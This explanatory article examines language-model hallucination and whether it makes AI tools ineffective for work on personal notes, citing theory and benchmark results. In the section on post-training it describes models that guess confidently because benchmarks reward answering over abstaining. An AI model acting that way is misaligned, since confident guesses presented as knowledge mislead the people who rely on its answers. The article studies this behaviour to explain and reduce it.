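# Hallucination in language models, and whether it makes generative AI ineffective for personal knowledge tasks

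## What is a hallucination, and what is a personal knowledge task?

A large language model is the computer program that writes the answers in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model makes without any sign of doubt, but that is false or not supported by its source. The problem became widely known after ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022. Since then, many people have started to use language models on their own material, such as lecture notes, meeting minutes, saved articles and PDFs. Whether hallucination makes the models ineffective for this work is a narrower question than whether chatbots are reliable in general, and answering it requires some understanding of how the models work and what counts as an error.

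### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. During training, developers run a large amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

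Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a chatbot can choose at random among the most probable tokens, rather than always picking the most likely one, which makes its writing more varied. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. Earlier prompts and answers in a conversation are also part of the text, so they affect everything that comes later.

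The source of the information in an answer matters more to a user than the model's word-by-word procedure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The paper treats a model as a probability distribution over whole texts, some valid and some erroneous.

When the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model answers from memory, meaning the patterns that training left in its parameters. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

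Suppose someone pastes Kalai's CV, including the date of birth, into the prompt. The model can then answer from supplied text, because the date is among the tokens it uses to compute the next one, and copying it becomes by far the most likely continuation. The amount of text a model can take in at once is its context window. When a collection is too large for that window, software can first search for the relevant passages and put only those in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

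When a user supplies a document, the model still draws on what it learned in training, and it can mix the two. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but is not in the reference text.

### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and omissions

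Researchers have not agreed on whether the remark about 1797 is a hallucination, partly because the word's meaning has changed. In early work on text generation, it meant output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that included something the article didn't. Once people began asking chatbots questions without providing a source, it came to cover false claims about the world as well.

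*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with an example in which the two senses conflict. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, along with the question of where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. That is correct about the world but fails as an answer from the passage, so we have to decide what to check the reply against before we can call it right or wrong.

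In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors, because a confident error, unlike a hedged one, gives the reader no cue to check it. Under their definition, a model that responds "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" is expressing uncertainty, not hallucinating. They audited the papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Comparisons of published hallucination rates can therefore be misleading, since the rates may measure different things.

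For work on documents, the useful division is between factual errors, faithfulness errors and omissions. Take an invented note, which its writer typed in a hurry:

> Paris in June. Ana can come if her exam is over by then. Hotel near the Gare de Lyon, €140 a night, no refunds. Don't book until Ana confirms. Want to go up the Eiffel Tower, open since 1899.

A model might summarise the note like this: "A June trip to Paris, with Ana if her exam is over. The hotel near the Gare de Lyon is €140 a night without refunds, so wait for Ana before booking. The Eiffel Tower, open since 1899, is on the list." Everything in the summary matches the note, but the tower opened in 1889, not 1899. The wrong date is a factual error, a statement that is false about the world, and the model copied it from the writer's note.

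Another attempt reads, "A June trip to Paris, with Ana if she can come; her exam ends on 5 June. The hotel near the Gare de Lyon is €140 a night without refunds, so wait for Ana before booking. The Eiffel Tower is on the list." The note has no date for the exam, so the date here is a faithfulness error, a statement that the supplied text does not support. It is still an error of this kind even if the exam ends on 5 June.

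A shorter version reads: "A June trip to Paris, perhaps with Ana. The hotel near the Gare de Lyon is €140 a night. The Eiffel Tower is on the list." Every word is accurate, but it has an omission. It leaves out that the hotel gives no refunds and that the writer meant to wait for Ana, which is arguably the only part of the note that anyone needed to remember.

An omission is not a hallucination in the sense above, because the model has stated nothing false or unsupported. The literature has no well-settled category for omissions. The closest one in Alansari and Luqman's survey is "context inconsistency", in which a model ignores or alters important facts in the text. A fair assessment of these tools still has to count omissions, because a user who relies on the short summary could lose the price of a hotel room.

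The categories can overlap. If the note had the correct year and the summary changed it to 1899, the summary would be both unfaithful to the note and false about the world. If the model silently corrected the writer's 1899 to 1889, the summary would be true but unfaithful, as in the Sherlock Holmes case. A traveller would welcome that correction, but a historian summarising someone else's diary would not.

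Outside sources often can't be used to check a model's output about personal notes. No reference work lists the date of Ana's exam or what a committee decided last Tuesday. For much of what people keep in their files, the note is the only standard to check against, so faithfulness errors and omissions are the main concern.

Researchers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in different ways. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that cannot be verified from the source. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

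### Why some writers prefer another word

Quite a few people dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", though they concede that fewer people understand it. Clinicians use that word for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect, as some patients with dementia or brain injury do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and applies the word both to confident falsehoods and to output that diverges from the user's input.

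Researchers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses the word only for arbitrary errors, such as when a model names the right target for the drug sotorasib on one try and a wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased, which excludes answers that flip between right and wrong.

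Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true. They argue that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process generates both true and false sentences. Some also conclude that connecting a model to a database will mostly make its text more convincing and will not ensure that it conveys what the database contains. That is a prediction about error rates, which researchers can test whichever term they prefer. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts part of these philosophers' view but argues that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit.

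Pantsar and Fabry reject all three metaphors because they think none helps anyone understand what has gone wrong. They ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these mistakes altogether. We might not lose much, but "hallucination" is the word most people know, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model perceives things.

### Personal knowledge tasks and Gemini Notebook

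A personal knowledge task is work on one's own notes and documents. The main ones are summarising one or more documents, tagging items by topic, finding the item that contains something half-remembered, and answering questions whose answers are in the files.

These tasks differ in how much freedom they give a model to invent content. Alansari and Luqman report that hallucination is less frequent when a model selects from limited, predefined options than when it composes open-ended text. Tagging from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted labels, is close to pure selection. The model can still choose the wrong label, but software can reject any label that is not on the list. Summaries and written answers are more open-ended, and a summary that paraphrases is more prone to hallucination than one that copies whole sentences from the source.

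Google built NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026, around these tasks. In *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) presented it as a notebook that lets users "ground" a language model in documents they choose. Grounding means supplying text and requiring the model to base its answer on it. They wrote that this seemed to reduce the risk of hallucinations, but still told users to check responses against the original material. More than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations were using the product by the time it was renamed, according to Woodward (2026) in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*.

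The user creates a notebook for a project and adds sources, which can be PDFs, web pages, Google Docs, audio files or YouTube videos. The chat panel then displays a summary of all the sources, as Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM* describes. Once a notebook has five or more sources, the software can label them and sort them by topic, and the user can rename, add or delete labels and move sources between them. An answer in one notebook cannot draw on the contents of another. When a notebook holds many sources, the system retrieves the passages that seem most relevant to the question and builds its response from those, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook*.

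Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources". The notebook is therefore a restricted corpus, meaning a closed set of documents that the model's answers should stay within. Answers carry citations, and a user can hover over one to read the quoted passage or click it to see the passage in context. If a request goes beyond the sources, the product may respond that it cannot answer.

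The word "only" describes how Google means NotebookLM to behave, but the underlying model has still learned from a vast amount of other text. The product has also grown beyond its original design. *Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026) announced that it could run code and use Google Search to find new sources, though the user still decides which ones to add. On the help page where Google promises answers from the user's sources, it also warns that the product can make mistakes and asks users to double-check it. The same page describes newer, experimental functions that can search the web and that work with or without sources, so a person testing whether the notebook stays within its documents has to know which functions are in use.

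### The argument in premises

The argument against using generative AI for personal knowledge tasks has several parts, but people usually just say that the models hallucinate and so are no good for such work.

1. Language models often make errors and state them with confidence.
2. The error rates behind that claim carry over to work on a user's own documents.
3. Users cannot catch the errors cheaply.
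4. Therefore generative AI is ineffective for personal knowledge tasks.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If the error rate fell to almost nothing once the minutes were in the prompt, frequent errors about strangers' birthdays would not matter much to somebody summarising those minutes. A defender of the argument has to show that the rate does not fall that far, or drop the comparison and show directly that models make too many errors on supplied documents. Even fairly frequent errors would be tolerable if a glance at a citation exposed them. The effort of checking therefore has to be weighed against the work that the tool saves. Someone who must reread a whole report to check its summary has saved no reading, though perhaps some writing.

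A tool is "ineffective" for a task if using it leaves the user worse off than doing the work by hand or not doing it at all. Making mistakes is not enough, because people who summarise and tag by hand also misread things and leave things out. Suppose a summary takes 20 minutes to write by hand, while the tool's version takes one minute to produce and five to check. The tool saves 14 minutes, so it is ineffective only if the errors that remain after the check do enough harm to outweigh that saving.

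It is often more realistic to compare using a tool with not doing the work at all. Hardly anyone will sit down to tag 300 saved articles, so the alternative to imperfect tags may be no tags. That is easy to improve on, but a tool can still make things worse. Without the summary, the traveller would have gone back to the note, seen the line about refunds, and waited for Ana.

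## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

A model's errors about strangers' birthdays may be a poor guide to its errors about a person's own notes, depending on what causes them. If the model errs because training left gaps in what it can recall, supplying the notes fills the gaps. But if it errs because developers rewarded it for answering when it should have declined, supplying the notes helps only when they contain the answer.

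The best-known explanation is that pretraining creates the errors, and post-training fails to remove them all because models that guess score better on the usual tests. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, often by scoring its answers and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Kalai and colleagues set out this explanation in September 2025, when three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gave a revised version in *Nature*.

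### Why pretraining produces errors

The paper assumes that the training text contains no errors, which rules out one obvious possible cause of false statements. It shows that a model which learns this text well will still generate some errors.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But pretraining aims for a model whose output matches the overall distribution of text, including text the model hasn't seen, which requires giving some probability to new statements.

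To estimate how many of those will be false, the authors compare writing with a simpler job, which they call "Is-It-Valid". The test presents a statement, and the answer is yes or no. Half of the statements come from real text, so they are valid, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test: look up the probability that the model gives the statement, and count a high probability as a yes. Writing is at least as hard, since a model that can't tell valid statements from false ones has no way to write only the valid ones. The authors make the comparison exact:

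> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong. The model's answer counts as yes if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. |V| is the number of valid ones. δ (delta) measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's confidence and reality. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that is above the 1/|E| cut-off and the share of real text that is above it.

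The proof covers the two ways of failing the test, which are accepting a false statement and rejecting a valid one. The test picks each false statement with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements make up only half the test, so the share of real text below the cut-off is twice the misclassification it causes. The share of the model's own output below the cut-off is the same to within δ. That output is false except for a very small amount, because there are only |V| valid statements and the model gives each one below the cut-off a probability of at most 1/|E|.

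Suppose a model has seen none of the birthdays of 1,000 people and never abstains. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes 365,000 possible statements. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each statement gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000. The model therefore answers no to everything and gets the valid half of the test wrong, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

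The formula allows a model with a large δ to make few errors, but pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model put too much probability on the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, so successful training makes that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster who is right about how often it rains. They reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward.

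### Facts that appear only once

The formula gives a high minimum error rate only where the model can't learn to tell true from false. A model can learn spelling from enough examples because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three sound like dissertations in Kalai's field because dissertation titles follow patterns too. The actual title was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which a model could not have worked out word for word from those patterns.

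For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate can be estimated from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first linked hallucination to this kind of count, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, including 20 species seen only once, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species.

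Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, giving a singleton rate of 20%. If users ask about people roughly as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated base model produces dates for these people anyway, and 364 out of 365 of those guesses are wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may have memorised the singletons perfectly, but their number indicates how many other birthdays are probably missing from the training text.

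The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the corrections apart from δ come to about 2 percentage points, which leaves a floor of about 18%. The authors also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the floor is close to the best that such a model can do. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for them.

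Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times in training. The 2026 version of the paper mentions obituaries and notes of town meetings as likely sources of singletons, which are facts that appear only once. A person's private notes normally don't appear in the training text at all, so a model answering from memory can only guess what somebody wrote last week.

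*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* came out, but not facts that follow from rules. The theorem also doesn't explain every error about arbitrary facts. For example, language models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned several times, in CVs, web pages and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database.

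Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by creating training sets with a known share of singletons. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would suggest a rise twice as steep, but miscalibration also increased, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. They also fine-tuned language models, training them further on a smaller set of texts (biographies), and found more hallucination when there were more singletons.

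Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, although the reduction was statistically significant in only six of the eight configurations they tried. The result supports the idea that good calibration contributes to hallucination. The paper's two listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala, who therefore appear to have reviewed a test of their own theory.

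According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. The benchmark tests models on concepts that don't exist, which they treat much like rare ones.

A model may not retain every fact it has seen, because its storage is limited. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that the best strategy for a model with too little memory, under a standard training objective, is to be highly confident about every fact and equally confident about some false claims. This works better than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. The proof assumes perfect training data and treats everything the model hasn't seen as false.

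True facts are rare among plausible statements, so a rough filter that accepts every fact and some falsehoods takes much less memory than an exact record. By Guo and Li's formula, a filter that accepts every fact and 1% of false statements needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes about 10 bits, and each further reduction takes more. Guo and Li found this pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones they fine-tuned on ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books. Their result helps to explain the confidence as well as the errors, because the filter doesn't distinguish the falsehoods it accepts from facts.

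### Why later training keeps the guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. A model with a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing, and zero by declining to answer.

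Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

They propose taking points away for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure of its answer can then expect to score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by giving it, so it does better to decline.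 At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it can expect to gain 0.6 points. Negative marking is an old idea, and the American SAT used to have it. Their new proposals are that the model should be told the penalty before it answers, and that the main benchmarks should apply it, not just a few specialised tests.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while giving few wrong answers. However, people often report only the accuracy. In an OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini (called gpt-5-thinking-mini in the post) with the older o4-mini. For the *Nature* paper, they ran both models again, once with the ordinary questions and once with an instruction to guess if unsure.

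| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 blog post | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 blog post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026 rerun | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026 rerun | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026 rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026 rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. The difference in errors nearly vanished when both models had to guess, so GPT-5-mini's advantage came mostly from declining to answer rather than from knowing more. It was still far from perfect at declining when it should. In the 2025 figures, it attempted 48 of every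 100 questions and answered more than half of those (26) incorrectly.

A simple safeguard was also tested on four stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, with Gemini's dropping from 71% to 61%, because the check discarded some right answers along with the wrong ones. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, all four scores rose, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the check improved the scores at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models scored below zero at a penalty of three points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

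This is good evidence that common scoring rules favour guessing, but weaker evidence about how much those rules contribute to hallucination in released models, because the authors didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under different rules. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower than o4-mini on accuracy, so a developer can resist leaderboard pressure.

### Other causes

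Training text contains falsehoods, and base models repeat them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Even accurate text can skew a model's responses if it is unbalanced. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes research in which models responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne, when local foods, drinks and names would have been more fitting.

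Developers may introduce errors when they fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zorik Gekhman and others, which found that fine-tuning on new information could lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. One possible reason is that fine-tuning rewards the model for stating things that nothing in its earlier training supported, and this becomes a habit. If so, people who want a model to know their notes would do better to put them in the prompt than to fine-tune the model on them.

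Researchers can partly predict whether a model's answer will be right from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. In principle, the model could use this signal to decide when to decline to answer. But the signal can be wrong, and Guo and Li's result gives a reason to expect such errors. If some false statements get the same confidence score as true ones, no cut-off can separate them, and the model will treat some things that merely look familiar as things it knows.

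Early mistakes can lead to later ones because a model builds on its own output, an effect researchers call snowballing. DeepSeek placed Adam Kalai's dissertation at Harvard in 2005, but it was at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Once it had written "Harvard", the rest of its answer had to fit a Harvard degree. Kalai and colleagues list snowballing among the causes of hallucination, but their formula applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, however it produces its sentences.

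### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, even though their own theorems might seem to imply the opposite. Several researchers have published proofs that it is inevitable, and in 2024 *Scientific American* ran an article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of the formula because its output is unlike ordinary text. So the theorems make errors inevitable for base models, but a developer can change a base model so that the theorems no longer apply.

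Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In the setting of Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper, they prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone won't eliminate these errors.

The conflict is smaller than it seems. Das and Srivastava assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so a model has no basis for choosing between them. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, which the calculator gets right without having seen them before. For arbitrary facts, the database program returns the answers it has stored and otherwise declines to answer, so it doesn't innovate. Some other proofs that hallucination is inevitable rely on problems no computer can solve, but a model can decline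 to answer those too.

Guo and Li show that a model with limited memory can't eliminate its false statements about arbitrary facts without also rejecting more true ones. Adding a filter afterwards only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but a general assistant that never hallucinated might decline so often that few people would want to use it.

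### What remains when the facts are in the prompt

The singleton argument no longer applies once the text in the prompt contains the answer. If the prompt includes the minutes of a committee meeting, the model can copy the date from them, however rarely that date appeared in training. A model can learn to match questions to passages from millions of other documents, so the task is more like spelling than like guessing birthdays. The limit on memory no longer applies either, which Guo and Li give as the reason retrieval reduces hallucination. These are strong reasons to doubt that error rates for answers from memory carry over to work on supplied documents, an assumption that the argument against using generative AI for personal knowledge tasks depends on.

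A model can also misread text in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting its letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. These errors come from a poor method of handling the text, so adding more documents won't fix them.

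Associations a model learned in training can also override what the prompt says. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because that is the usual advice for short distances, even though the car needs to be there. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests one answer but a condition in the prompt rules it out. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

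In a second test, the researchers described a scientist in terms that suited two candidates, then added a fact that excluded one of them. For instance, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, except that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because the words "special relativity" appear with his name so often in training. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact separately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all the errors.

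Hu and colleagues designed these questions as traps, and ordinary notes contain far fewer of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to the error rate on a typical document. They do suggest that the risk is highest where a note departs from what is usual. If someone's bread recipe leaves out the salt on purpose, a model that rewrites it might well put the salt back.

Summarising can also introduce errors, because shortening a text often means joining things that the source keeps apart. Suppose a meeting's minutes read, "Rent went up 12% in March. The committee voted to look for a new office." A model could shorten this to "The committee voted to look for a new office because of a 12% rent rise." The sentence reads naturally and may be true, but the minutes give no reason for the vote. The added "because" is a faithfulness error. People who take minutes make the same kind of error, and it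 is easy to miss when every other detail is right.

Kalai and colleagues stress that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. If someone asks when Ana's exam is and the prompt contains only the Paris note, the model should say that the note doesn't give a date. It may give one anyway if its post-training favoured answering over declining.

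## How often are models wrong when they answer from memory?

Models differ a great deal in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The models get no documents or search tool, so they have to answer from memory. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

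Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model would need to check a reliable source counts as not attempting the question.

An automated system writes the questions from authoritative publications and discards ambiguous ones. The researchers also test the questions on leading models and use the results to keep the set difficult, so a high error rate is partly by design. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 it had already published, and added new ones. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades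 the answers.

### Wrong answers out of what?

The benchmark has three main scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, because it leaves out the questions that the model got right:

> hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + not attempted)

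At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 22% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was 69%, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions in every 100 that it did not get right. The model was right about three times as often as it was wrong, though readers could easily take a 69% hallucination rate to mean that it is wrong most of the time.

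Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

| Rounded shares | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Partially right or not attempted, of all questions | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, of all questions not answered correctly) | 69% | 11% |
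| Wrong, of answers that were either right or wrong | 24% | 7% |

The last row is the most useful for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. On questions like these, about one in four of Fable's answers and about one in fourteen of Carbon's would be wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It therefore got only between 2% and 4% of all questions wrong, but gave a partial answer or none to at least half of them.

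Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With no penalty for errors, Fable scores 68 points and Carbon 59. With a penalty of one point per error, as in the net score, Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. With a penalty of three points per error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable only 2. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about half a point.

Hallucination rates can also differ a lot between models that give wrong answers equally often. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the original questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest at the time. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, the same share as Fable 5.1 on the newer set. Fable's hallucination rate is much higher mainly because the rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable has far fewer of those.

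### Longer answers with sources

Most of what people ask chatbots doesn't have a one-word answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in conversations that each begin with one of 950 questions. Legal cases, research and medical guidelines have 250 questions each, and programming has 200. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model answers three times. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

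Another language model, GPT-5-mini, grades the answers. In the first three fields, software extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and opens the cited source, including PDFs. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the reference exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. A real reference can fail the second check. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the questions should have answers that don't change over time.

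For programming, the judge checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one. The overall average combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the starting questions in each field except programming and checked up to five claims from each answer.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode (in which it reasons before answering), were tested both with and without web search.

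| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (per claim) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions (per claim) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (per claim) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (per response) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

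Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance.

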